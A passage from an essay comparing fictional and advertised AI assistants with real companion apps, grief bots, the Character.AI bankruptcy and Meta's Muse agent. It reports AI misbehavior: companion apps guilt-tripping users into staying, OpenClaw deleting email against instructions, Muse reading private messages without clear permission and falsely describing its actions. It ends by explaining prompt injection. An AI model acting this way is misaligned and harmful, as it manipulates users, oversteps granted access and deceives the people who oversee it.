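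These findings support the idea that chatbots give short-term comfort, but they also give some reason to worry about heavy use, especially by people with little other support. The public is more pessimistic. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 39 percent of American adults said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19 percent said they do more to help. These figures measure opinion, and most of the respondents have never used a chatbot for loneliness.

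Practical dependence like that of Card's Ender, who cannot get into his own bank account without his assistant, may be more common than the emotional dependence in Jonze's film. Rainie and Anderson found that 39 percent of users thought they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how popular companion apps responded when people said goodbye. More than a third of the replies tried to keep the user from leaving, for instance by making them feel guilty. In experiments, people who received such replies sent up to 14 times as many further messages. Samantha in *Her* ends the relationship because she has outgrown it, but a company that earns money from subscriptions or attention has a reason to build a companion that never leaves.

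### When the company changes the model

Both works from 2013 have a scene in which the connection fails. Martha drops her phone and panics. Theodore sees the message "Operating System Not Found", runs through the streets and falls before he learns that Samantha had shut down to install an upgrade that she and other systems wrote. Real users have felt similar distress, but usually because of a change the company made.

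Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play in February 2023, soon after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Many users said their partner had become cold or turned into a stranger. The company restored the old behavior for existing users the following month.

The same thing happened on a larger scale when OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and removed the previous model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. GPT-4o was warm and talkative, and OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to it that April. Users who liked it protested at once. In a public question session, one told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman promised the next day that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back.

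OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, after two weeks' notice and another round of protests. The company said only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

OpenAI had a fair argument, since a company can't maintain every old model forever, and an overly agreeable one may be bad for the people who love it most. The users' complaint was also reasonable, because OpenAI initially gave them no warning. No character in the four stories has to deal with a company's product decisions.

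The protests also differed from the film in how users felt about one another. Theodore is devastated to learn that Samantha also talks with thousands of other people. GPT-4o's users knew from the start that they shared the model, and they became allies who signed the same petitions.

### Replicas of the dead

"Be Right Back" had a counterpart within three years. In 2015 Eugenia Kuyda, who ran a startup called Luka, trained a chatbot on the messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died that year, and in 2016 she let the public talk to it. Most responses were positive, but four of Kuyda's friends found it disturbing. She had watched the episode after his death and wondered whether such a program would help her let go or was "just having a dead person in your attic". The chatbot led her to found Replika, a product for people who wanted a new friend.

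Project December, which the game designer Jason Rohrer opened in 2020, let anyone make a simulation from a short description and a sample of writing. A Canadian man used it to talk to a simulation of his fiancée, who had died eight years before. Each simulation used prepaid credits and ended when they ran out. Charlie Brooker, who wrote "Be Right Back", recalls a scene in which Martha runs out of credit and has to buy more. He thinks the crew filmed it, but it isn't in the episode.

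By 2023 Super Brain, a Chinese company, was selling talking video replicas of dead relatives. In 2022 Amazon had demonstrated Alexa reading a story in a dead grandmother's voice, but the feature was not a product.

There is little evidence about how such replicas affect mourners. Xygkou and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who had used chatbots while grieving. They mostly found the chatbots helpful and knew they weren't talking to the dead, which is more or less Martha's position before the android arrives. The study can't show how often such use goes badly, because it covered only ten volunteers.

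In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) worry more about the companies that offer replicas of the dead. In one of their hypothetical cases, a replica of a grandmother starts recommending a food delivery service. They want companies to offer a dignified way to retire a replica. Brooker had already shown this need through Martha, who can neither use her replica nor get rid of it.

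### Character.AI

The largest real-world test of these stories is Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021. Its users write characters and chat with them or with characters other people wrote. Some are friends or therapists, and many are romantic partners.

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, links his death to a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with a character on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October, and other families followed. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations. In early 2026 it settled several of the lawsuits, so no jury decided in those cases how far the chatbots were to blame.

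In 2024 Google hired Character.AI's founders and paid a license fee of $2.7 billion, a figure repeated in AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It estimated its assets and debts at between $50 million and $100 million each.

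When a companion company goes bankrupt, its users' conversations are among its main assets. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions on user data for any sale of Character.ai, and that the 48-page standard contract for bidders contained none of them.

On November 14 Character.AI proposed an opening bidder for the app and its data, a company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition that had existed for one day. It wanted to keep the backer secret, but a judge made it reveal the name, Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. By then 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale. They said the data included the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

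Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction. The company's December 2 statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is a little over a dollar per account, with the brand and the AI models included. Disney will pay $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims.

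Character.AI says that the deal is not a sale to a data buyer, that people will keep their characters and chat histories, and that no accounts of users under 18 will transfer. But the company can only exclude the minors it can identify. More than a third of nine-year-olds have used chatbots that officially exclude them, so the buyer may well receive some children's chats from accounts listed as adult.

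None of the four stories has anything like this. Only Stephenson put a child at the center, and the nobleman who ordered the child's book wanted his granddaughter to have an interesting life. Card came closest to showing a companion at the mercy of an institution. In the sequels, a government shuts down Jane's network to destroy her, but it acts out of fear. Character.AI's users had to wait for a Delaware bankruptcy judge to consider whether to approve the sale at a hearing on December 7 and 8.

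## Who used assistants, when, and who paid

Few of the stories show anyone paying for an assistant. In *Her*, Theodore sees an advertisement and sets up the software at home, but nobody mentions a price. The professor in *Knowledge Navigator* presumably got his tablet from his university. Most of the stories also don't show how common the software is. AT&T, by contrast, promised its services to every viewer in its 1993 "You Will" campaign and named itself as the supplier.

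### "You will"

David Fincher, later a well-known film director, made the advertisements, and the actor Tom Selleck narrated them. Each ended by naming AT&T as the company that would bring the new services. In one scene, Selleck asked viewers whether they had ever had an assistant who lived in their computer. Android Authority's *AT&T accurately predicted the future in 1993* (2018) lists virtual assistants among the campaign's correct predictions.

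The table covers 13 of the scenes. It has no stretch column because AT&T gave no dates. The reach grades are estimates for the United States. They apply to the service, not the equipment shown, so a text message from the beach counts as the fax in the scene.

| Scene | Difficulty | First product to do it in full | Capability | Reach | What people use now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions on a screen in the car | 2 | Hertz's NeverLost, 1995 | 2 | 2 | A phone |
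| A fax from the beach | 1 | EO Personal Communicator, 1993 | 2 | 2 | Text messages |
| Paying a toll without slowing down | 1 | Oklahoma's Pikepass, 1991 | 2 | 1 | A tag on the windshield |
| Concert tickets from a cash machine | 2 | Ticketmaster's website, 1996 | 2 | 2 | A website or app |
| Saying goodnight to a baby by video from a phone booth | 2 | NTT Docomo's video phones, 2001 | 2 | 2 | A phone |
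| Opening a door by voice | 2 | Schlage Sense, 2015 | 2 | 0 | A key |
| A medical history carried in the wallet | 2 | None yet | 1 | 1 | Each hospital's own website |
| Attending a meeting barefoot | 2 | Microsoft NetMeeting, 1997 | 2 | 2 | A laptop |
| Any film at any moment | 2 | Netflix streaming, 2007 | 2 | 2 | Streaming services |
| A phone call on the wrist | 3 | Samsung's watch phone, 1999 | 2 | 1 | A smartwatch |
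| Checking out a whole shopping cart at once | 3 | Amazon Go, 2018 | 2 | 0 | A cashier or self-checkout |
| Doing business in a language one doesn't speak | 4 | Skype Translator, 2015 | 2 | 0 | An interpreter, or English |
| An assistant who lives in the computer | 3 | The original Siri app, 2010 | 2 | 2 | Phone assistants and chatbots |

AT&T scores 96 percent for capability and 65 percent for reach, the highest reach score of any story graded so far. Its predictions were easy to meet, because drivers in Oklahoma were already paying tolls at full speed and most of the other services had at least a prototype. AT&T also set no deadline, so its predictions have had 33 years to come true. The three zeros for reach count as errors because AT&T told viewers that they would do these things.

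The assistant's grade is the most debatable. Its scene is too short to show what it can do, so the table's criterion is only a personal assistant. If AT&T meant a personal agent, the date would be 2025 or 2026 and the reach grade would be 0.

Twenty-five years after the campaign, KQED, a public radio station in San Francisco, found its predictions "all slightly askew" because AT&T had projected the future onto the pay phones and cash machines of the early 1990s. The reach score would fall from 65 to 42 percent if the predictions had to come true through the fax, the cash machine and the phone booth themselves.

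AT&T was most clearly wrong about who would supply the technology. Gizmodo's *6 Ways Uncanny AT&T Ads Predicted the Future in 1993* is only partly right to credit a crowd of startups that did not exist at the time, since several firms in the table, including Microsoft and Samsung, were already large. AT&T did supply the beach fax through EO, a company it majority-owned, whose tablet could send faxes over a cellular connection. EO closed in 1994. The first iPhone also ran on a network called AT&T, but that company was SBC, which had bought the old AT&T in 2005 and taken its name.

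*With Innovation, You Will* (2025) counts 14 technologies in a montage of the ads and says the last of them arrived in 2025, when Apple released the AirPods Pro 3 with live translation. Skype already translated video calls in 2015, so 2025 is too late for the idea, though perhaps fair for a version that ordinary travelers might use. The essay names medical records as the weakest result and attributes this to regulation.

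Journalists made AT&T's mistake about suppliers too. In April 1993 *Time* put the "info highway" on its cover. Elmer-DeWitt (2010), in *The Info Highway*, reread his own story 17 years later and called some of its predictions "naive, foolish and wrong". *Time*'s correspondents had reported on interactive television, which telephone, cable and satellite companies were building in expensive trials. One of those companies was Time Warner, the magazine's owner, whose best-known trial, in Orlando, closed in 1997. Elmer-DeWitt had also been learning about the internet, which eventually won but then had fewer than 15 million users. He called it the "dark horse" in the race and ranked it behind the companies with money and customers, a natural judgment in 1993.

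### From demonstration to everyday use

Viewers who see software working in a film tend to assume that most people will soon have it. The record has three separate dates: when someone first showed a working version, when customers could first get one, and when a tenth of American adults used it. The last date is usually approximate, and further research could find earlier demonstrations for several rows.

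| Function | Working demonstration | Available to customers | Used by a tenth of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video call | 1964, AT&T's Picturephone | 1970, Picturephone service in Pittsburgh | About 2010 |
| Spoken commands to a computer | 1962, IBM's Shoebox | 1984, Apricot Portable | About 2012 |
| Recommendations based on people with similar tastes | 1994, Ringo, from Pattie Maes's group | 1995, Firefly | About 2000 |
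| Mail sorted by what its owner cares about | 1993, Maes and Kozierok's agent | 2010, Gmail's Priority Inbox | About 2013 |
| Translated conversation at a distance | 1993, a link between laboratories in Japan, Germany and the US | 2015, Skype Translator | Not yet |
| Written conversation on any subject | 2020, Google's Meena | 2022, ChatGPT | 2023 |
| Errands on websites | 2022, Adept's ACT-1 | 2025, OpenAI's Operator | Not yet |

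The longest delays came after a product went on sale. Video calls took about 40 years to get from the first customers to a tenth of adults, and spoken commands took nearly 30. A video phone is useless unless the other person has one, and early ones were expensive. AT&T began selling the VideoPhone 2500 for about $1,500 in 1992 and found few buyers. This was its second failure to sell video calls, and a year later its ads promoted them with the baby in the phone booth.

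Mail sorting and translation stayed in the laboratory for most of their history. Maes's mail program needed an email service that allowed it access, and translation needed better methods.

ChatGPT spread in only months. Pew Research Center found that 14 percent of American adults had tried it by March 2023. It was free, ran in a browser people already had, and was useful even if nobody else used it. Product recommendations had spread quickly for similar reasons, since shoppers got them without asking.

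Apple set its film *Knowledge Navigator* in 2011, almost exactly when the share of Americans making video calls reached a tenth. The film had seemed too cautious because a video call with shared data was possible by 1997.

### Products that failed

In the stories, the assistant already works well when the audience first sees it. Real companies sold several assistants that didn't, and these failed for different reasons.

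Apple's Newton cost $699 in 1993 and read handwriting so badly that the comic strip *Doonesbury* mocked it for a week. The Palm Pilot, released in 1996 for $299, sold far better because Palm promised less. Owners had to learn a simplified alphabet that the device could read reliably, and they could copy their calendar to a desktop computer by pressing one button.

Microsoft Bob, released in March 1995 for about $100, replaced the usual screen with a cartoon house where characters such as a dog named Rover offered guidance. It needed more memory than many home computers had. Rover could explain a letter-writing program but could not write the letter. Microsoft withdrew Bob within about a year. Clippy, its successor in Office, reached more people because it came with software that most offices already owned. It often appeared at the wrong time, and its wide distribution led more people to dislike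 it.

Cortana had a decent voice, and Microsoft put it on every Windows 10 computer from 2015, a year after introducing it. But people mostly wanted to talk to a phone, in the car or the kitchen, and few people owned a Windows phone. iPhone owners had to open an app to use Cortana but could start Siri by pressing a button. Microsoft closed the phone apps in 2021 and the Windows app in 2023.

Facebook's M is the closest ancestor of Muse. From August 2015, Facebook let a small group of people, mostly in California, ask M in its Messenger app to do almost anything, such as order flowers, book a restaurant table or argue with the cable company. Facebook employed people to do whatever the software couldn't, which was most of the work, according to press accounts. Users liked having M do their errands, but each request took up a worker's time, so Facebook could not offer M to everyone. It ended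 the service in January 2018, eight years before it had software that could do those errands.

Humane's AI Pin failed while chatbots were succeeding. It was a badge worn on the chest that answered questions aloud and projected text onto the wearer's palm. From April 2024 it cost $699 plus $24 a month. Reviewers found it slow, hot and often wrong. It also had no access to the apps, messages and photographs on its owner's phone, so people who bought it to get away from their phones still had to carry them. HP bought most of Humane's assets in February 2025, and the pins stopped working that month.

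### Who has an agent in December 2026

By 2026 chatbots were in common use. Rainie and Anderson's figure, 65 percent of American adults using them in a week, would score a 2 for reach. Personal agents are at a much earlier stage, and Muse has the best public numbers among them.

*Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported those totals on October 1, a little over three weeks after the launch. The weekly figure matches The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which relied on Meta's internal data. More than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week, and more than 4 million were using it in some way. The difference presumably includes people who read what Muse sent them without asking for anything, as personal agents are meant to allow.

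Three weeks later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse and that a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). That would be about 2.5 million daily users. The market research firm Sensor Tower, which estimates app use from outside, reached the same number for October 16 (Ammon News, *Meta's Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days*, 2026). The outside estimate is reassuring because Meta has an interest in reporting a large number.

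Newer figures come from *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界 that cites Sensor Tower and the bank Morgan Stanley. Over the 30 days to early December, people downloaded Muse about 510,000 times a day, twice the rate of its first month, and about 70 percent of the downloads were outside the United States. The "more than 700 million users" in the headline are, according to the article, all the people with internet access in the countries where Muse is available, most of whom have never opened it.

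The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so a tenth would be 27 million. Sensor Tower counted 10.2 million American downloads of Muse by mid-October. The latest month adds about 4.6 million, and the three weeks in between perhaps another 5 or 6 million, for a total of about 20 million. Some of the people who downloaded Muse have surely stopped using it. A reach grade of 0 still seems right for personal agents, though it may not last through 2027.

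Availability varies by product:

| Product | Price | Who can use it | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Free for most tasks; a subscription for heavier use | Adults in the US, Canada, Mexico, Brazil, Japan, Singapore, Australia, the UK and the EU | iPhone, Android, web; WhatsApp in several countries |
| dots | Only with a paid ChatGPT plan, from Plus upward | Subscribers, including those in Europe since December 2 | ChatGPT, Slack, Microsoft Teams |
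| Siri AI | Included with the device | Owners of newer Apple devices, in a limited set of languages | The device itself |
| OpenClaw | Free software; the owner pays for a computer and usually for a model | Anyone able to install it | The owner's computer, through chat apps |

*Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Muse launched in Britain on November 24 with local shops and travel services. The European Union followed on December 7. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) suggests using it to book a ski weekend in the French Alps, and *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) says Meta plans to bring Muse to its glasses in the EU in the coming months. The stories don't include staggered launches like these. Dimitrios, a character in the European Union's story set in 2010, could walk into any café and expect his device to work.

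### Who pays

Most people in the stories are professionals, including a professor, a car company manager, a business traveler, and a researcher at something like Xerox. Their employers could pay for the equipment. AT&T's ads also showed parents and people on holiday, and AT&T expected them to pay through the phone bill. *The Diamond Age* is the only story in which a poor person has an assistant, and Nell's assistant, the Primer, is a stolen copy.

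Selling assistants directly to users worked on phones, which people bought anyway, but failed with the Newton and the AI Pin. Employers have been steadier customers. Since 2023 Microsoft has sold its Copilot to companies for $30 per worker per month, and OpenAI included a business plan in the first release of dots. On September 29, Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026) introduced *Muse for Small Business*, which is meant for owners who are both employer and user.

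Most people, though, now use free assistants, so someone else has to pay. A few critics expected this. In his mid-1990s article "The Information Highway From Hell", Jeff Johnson, chairman of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, worried that large companies would take over the network and use it to push advertisements and sell things, according to KQED. He described much of the commercial web fairly well, but shopping agents can ignore advertisements, which weakens the business he feared.

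Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta would charge businesses a fee when Muse helped to complete a sale. He said that shopping was the most common use of Muse and that the average purchase was over $200. He also said that Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its existing apps, and that he expects Muse to earn more. Constantin reports that Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations separate from advertising.

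That is a lot to collect in fees. Meta has not published a rate, but if it took 3 percent, Muse would earn $6 on a $200 purchase and would need 50 such purchases a year from one person to earn $300. Few households buy that much online through any single service. Either the fees will be higher, or travel and other large purchases will make up most of the spending, or subscriptions will have to cover the difference.

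A fee from sellers also gives Meta a reason to care which shop Muse chooses. Osmonbekov notes that shops could lose control of how customers find them, and that Meta would gain influence over where people spend their money. Phil had no apparent conflict of this kind, because nobody in the film mentions who runs him.

### Will the agents of 2026 last?

The journalist Casey Newton (2026), in *Muse is having a moment*, asked two weeks after the launch whether consumer agents were "the future — or a mirage". Decent evidence supports both answers.

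The optimists can point to Muse's retention, the share of new users who still open an app some days after installing it. In September, 30 percent of American users returned to Muse after seven days, compared with an average of 19 percent for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. By December 4 the figure for Muse was 45 percent, slightly above Facebook's 43. Apps that people try out of curiosity usually lose users faster than that. People also trust Muse with money, so much that Meta had to ask Stripe to raise its credit limits in the first week. And unlike M, Muse does the work without a hidden staff.

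The doubters can point to how Meta got its users. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse took up 39 percent of Meta's advertising spending in October, up from 23 percent in September. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) notes that these shares don't give a dollar amount, but Meta is a large advertiser and also promotes Muse to the 3.6 billion people who use its other apps every day. A newcomer without that audience might have found a tenth as many users. Three-quarters of the people who had set up a Muse by October were not using it daily.

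Cost is the other worry. Meta spent almost $35 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter, mostly for AI, and its free cash flow was negative. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, reports that Zuckerberg expects to cut the cost of running Muse to less than a tenth and is building capacity for over a billion people. The cut is plausible because costs of this kind have been falling quickly. But an agent that works all night uses far more computing than a chatbot that waits for a question, and cheaper computing may lead people to hand over more work.

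Amazon's Alexa is the precedent that should worry Meta most. Amazon sold Echo speakers cheaply, hoping owners would shop through them. Owners asked for music and kitchen timers instead, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Alexa survived because Amazon could afford the losses. Muse is better placed because its users are already shopping.

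The plan could still fail if shops don't take part. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, acknowledged that adoption among businesses "will likely be uneven", because some don't want to lose direct contact with their customers. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on the Personal Agent Protocol, a shared standard for customers' and businesses' agents to deal with each other. If large shops refuse to adopt it, Muse will have to keep using websites built for people, and some of those, like Amazon's, may block it.

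Personal agents will probably outlast the Newton and M, because they run on phones that people already own and do much of what their makers promise. They are much less certain to stay free. The better test will come when Meta cuts its advertising for Muse. If new users still return at the December rate, the optimists are right.

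## Which harms the stories foresaw and which they missed

Muse could also lose users by alarming them. On November 18, 2026, ten weeks after the launch, Reuters reported that Meta employees had caught the agent reading private messages and sending them bank balances they didn't recognize. Hardly anything goes wrong in the corporate films. About the worst failure is an error message on Julie's computer in *Starfire*, and AT&T's advertisements contain no failures.

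Researchers were not much franker than advertisers about how their technology might fail. In *The Brave New World of Ambient Intelligence*, Friedewald, Vildjiounaite and colleagues (2006) reviewed more than 70 projects on ambient intelligence (computers that sit unnoticed in people's surroundings and respond to them) and concluded that most of the scenarios gave a "rather too sunny view" of the future.

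Some people did write about harm, including researchers who were building agents themselves. Their warnings are specific enough to check against events.

### Damage done while obeying

In the early 1990s Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, worked on "softbots", programs that carried out computer tasks for their owners. In their 1994 paper, *The First Law of Robotics*, they asked how to stop such software from doing damage while it obeyed. In one of their examples, someone tells a softbot to bring a disk below 90 percent full, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. In another, a construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

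Their title refers to Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being, which outranks its duty to obey. They turned part of that idea into two kinds of standing instruction:

- **dont-disturb:** if a condition holds when the agent starts, it must still hold after every step.
- **restore:** if a condition holds when the agent starts, it must hold again at the end, unless the order itself makes that impossible.

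An owner could protect documents with a dont-disturb rule that every file must stay either on the disk or on a backup tape. This kind of rule takes priority over the owner's orders. To make the agent clean up after itself, the owner could add a restore rule, which ranks below orders, requiring it to recompress any file it had to unpack. Both kinds of rule compare the world with the state in which the agent found it, so the agent doesn't have to repair what was already wrong. For the same reason, a set of dont-disturb rules can never contradict itself.

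Before the agent adds a step to its plan, it checks the step's effects against every rule. If a step would break one, the agent has four options:

1. It can ignore the conflict if the supposed damage was already there at the start.
2. If the damage happens only under some condition, it can make sure that the condition is false.
3. It can make the effect harmless, for instance by copying a document to tape before deleting it.
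4. It can reject the step and look for another way.

If there is no safe way to carry out an order, the agent refuses it. In the disk example, only the last two options work, because the documents exist and deletion always removes them.

Weld and Etzioni's method needs an agent that knows everything relevant, a world that only the agent changes, and actions with predictable results. They acknowledged this and said the most important remaining problem was to relax the first two conditions. An agent on the web meets none of the three. The rules also concern changes to the world, and reading a private letter changes nothing on the disk, so an owner would have to think of reading as damage and write a rule against it.

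Meta's Sentinel, which checks what Muse proposes to do, is probably the nearest equivalent in 2026 to a don't-disturb rule. But Muse's owner can permanently approve an action, while a don't-disturb rule would hold even against the owner's later orders.

Agents have since done what Weld and Etzioni feared. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, said that OpenClaw had started deleting her email although she had told it to ask before acting. She said the program had lost her instruction when it condensed its record of a long session. A standing rule is unreliable if the agent keeps it in notes that it may later shorten.

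Weld and Etzioni also predicted that society would reject autonomous agents without some credible means of making them safe. They overestimated society's caution. Millions of people downloaded Muse before anybody outside Meta knew much about how often it made mistakes. Weld and Etzioni were more realistic in expecting users to be extremely annoyed by agents that try to protect people from themselves.

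### Control, inflated hopes and advertisers

Donald Norman, a psychologist who studied how people use machines, was at Apple when he wrote that the main difficulties with agents would be social. In *How might people interact with agents*, Norman (1994) argued that people needed to feel in control. They should be able to see what an agent had done and undo what they didn't like, and the agent should not take expensive or unwanted actions without explicit permission. He compared this to bank records, which many people want to be able to check even though they seldom find an error.

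Muse and dots follow much of this advice, since they ask before they spend money. Letting users undo actions is harder, because software can restore a deleted calendar entry but can't take back an address once a stranger has seen it.

Norman was equally worried about inflated expectations. When software recognizes spoken words, he wrote, people assume that it understands language, and a human face strengthens that impression. He imagined an advertisement for "Helena, your friendly agent" seven years after Apple, then his employer, had made *Knowledge Navigator*. Apple later gave a clear example of the problem when it advertised Siri features too early.

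Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, opposed agents altogether. In his 1995 essay *Agents of Alienation*, he named Microsoft Bob, the Newton, AT&T's "You will" campaign and Nicholas Negroponte's magazine columns as examples of the same mistake. By his account, Negroponte replied that making such an argument in public was "irresponsible".

One of Lanier's objections was that "advertising will transform into the art of controlling agents", by bribery or hacking. He developed the idea in *My Problem with Agents*, written for *Wired*, where he expected "counter-agent agencies" to find out how agents worked and design offers to attract them, as flowers attract bees. Ordinary people without that inside information would become invisible. He thought this would matter most when agents chose people's medicine and their children's schooling.

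Another objection was that agents would narrow what their users saw. Lanier argued that an agent would have a cartoon idea of its owner, who would then see a cartoon of the world. Someone interested in Balinese ritual would get travel programs, and then a travel game show. Recommendation software is the obvious place to look for this, but researchers still disagree about how far it narrows what people read and watch. There is no good evidence yet on whether personal agents, which are a few months old, have this effect.

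His deepest worry is nearly impossible to test. He believed that people would simplify their own lives and tastes to make the software look clever, so an agent might seem clever only because its user had become less so. Some people did adapt to their software, and he observed Newton owners contorting themselves to take simple notes. Language models have mostly reduced the need for this, because they can handle vague and badly spelled requests.

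Lanier said he would be satisfied if users could edit what an agent does, but he thought the agent would then no longer be autonomous. OpenClaw is evidence against that, because its owner can rewrite the files that hold its memory and character, and it still works through the night. His complaint applies better to the underlying language model, which no owner can read or edit in the same way.

### Dark scenarios

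The European research project SWAMI (Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence) deliberately wrote unhappy stories in response to cheerful ones that promised a seamless world. In one example of that world, from CORDIS's *The potential dangers of ambient intelligence*, people could buy a car by phone and wouldn't need to carry a driving license, because the car would know their status.

*Dark scenarios* (Wright and colleagues, 2010) describes how the project team drafted four stories after a workshop with outside experts, then checked that the technology was plausible and that newspapers had reported similar events.

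In the first story, Maruja asks her shopping software for a "really funny" present for a friend who is getting married. It finds one and messages her while she is presenting to a client. She accidentally opens the message on the big screen, which shows an advertisement for a sex product, and she can't get her presentation back on track. The company's system automatically turns the meeting's audio into minutes. The advertisement had no sound, so the minutes leave it out. Her boss reads only that she presented badly, and she will probably lose her bonus.

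At lunch her agent recommends a Chinese restaurant, although she dislikes Chinese food. It has no record of her sandwich because she paid cash. Annoyed, she switches off nearly everything, and later finds that she missed two calls from her boss and a friend who was in a nearby pub.

Other people suffer too. Maruja is wearing a blouse borrowed from her friend Claire. A gang reads its electronic tag, finds Claire's address in the shop's customer database and breaks into her apartment, thinking she is out. Claire is at home, and one of them punches her in the face. In the second story, a retired man uses his wrist device to locate a former colleague at a railway station. He walks up to say hello and finds the colleague with a younger woman who is not his wife.

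That second story ends in a bus crash after a youngster hacks the traffic lights in Florence. An 84-year-old passenger dies partly because her insurer wouldn't pay for a newer health monitor, so she isn't on the paramedics' automatic list. The third is about a company that trades in personal data and hides a theft by its staff.

Searching for newspaper reports kept the stories believable but also made the predictions easier. The footnotes cite a 2005 US law against devices that change traffic lights, a teenager who hacked Paris Hilton's phone and several reports of spyware. The stories therefore include many burglars and blackmailers, but the method was much less likely to produce a harm without precedent in the news of 2005.

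Crimes like the raid on Claire's apartment haven't become a known problem with assistants. Maruja's small humiliations are much closer to what people reported in 2026.

### What Meta's employees reported

Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reviewed more than two dozen posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. Many came from a group where staff report faults to the team that builds the agent. Employees complained of a childcare request they hadn't made, unsolicited career advice and orders they hadn't placed.

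One man was using Muse to check fishing weather and tides when it gave his balance as $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He said he had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that it was sending him somebody else's figures.

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, called the cases "isolated incidents". He said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, meaning that the model had made the information up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters couldn't establish whether the information was leaked or invented. Exact cents and real bank names suggest a leak, but language models easily invent such details. An invented balance is less serious than a leaked one, though it could still mislead someone who relied on it to pay the rent.

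The evidence about private messages is stronger. A Meta employee reported that Muse had reminded her, on her personal phone, to answer her sister's Signal message. Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them. The employee was sure she had not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

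Reuters asked staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the effects of AI, to help test this. When testers told Muse to read Signal messages, it did so on an Android phone and an Apple laptop, without using the Connector tool that owners are supposed to use to link their apps. On the phone it read the notifications, and on the laptop it combined screenshots with features meant for people with disabilities. The messages were already readable on the owner's screen, so Signal's encryption had not failed.

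The testers asked Muse to read the messages, so their results show that it could access them, not how often it does so unasked. *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* (Сизов, 2026) also reports that Meta told TechCrunch its staff use different versions of Muse from the public's. That is a reasonable caution about the employees' posts, but it doesn't explain results that people outside the company obtained.

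It also doesn't explain an earlier complaint from Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.* He was exchanging messages about the new iPhones with his podcast partner when Muse suggested that the conversation would make a good column. Muse also mentioned a message from his editor about Monday's deadline. Aten remembered explicitly refusing it access to his messages. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* (2026) adds that Muse gave him a false account of what it had done. Apple changed its operating system in November to give people more control over the data that agents use.

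Roberts said that Muse can use other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. That may be narrowly true of the laptop, whose owner had approved screenshots during setup. But few people who let an agent see the screen so that it can help with a form will realize that it can also see their sister's messages. Norman wanted users to have an accurate idea of what an agent was doing, which they lacked here.

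Two dozen posts can't show how often the agent fails, because Meta's staff were looking for faults and millions of other people may have had no trouble. The posts do show what kinds of failure occur. Meta's terms of service make users responsible for what the agent does.

### Prompt injection

Norman also came close to describing what is now the best-known weakness of AI agents. In the early 1990s programmers were experimenting with emails that contained small programs. He had seen a harmless demonstration in which such a program asked permission, searched the recipient's address book and sent the results to the sender. But he pointed out that a program might ask for one thing and do another. Telescript programs carried permits to guard against the same danger.

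Prompt injection can have the same result without a program. It is text placed in a web page, message or file that an AI system wrongly obeys as if its user had written it. A language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, and nothing reliably separates the instructions from the rest. When someone asks an agent to sort their email, anyone who wrote to them can try to give it instructions.

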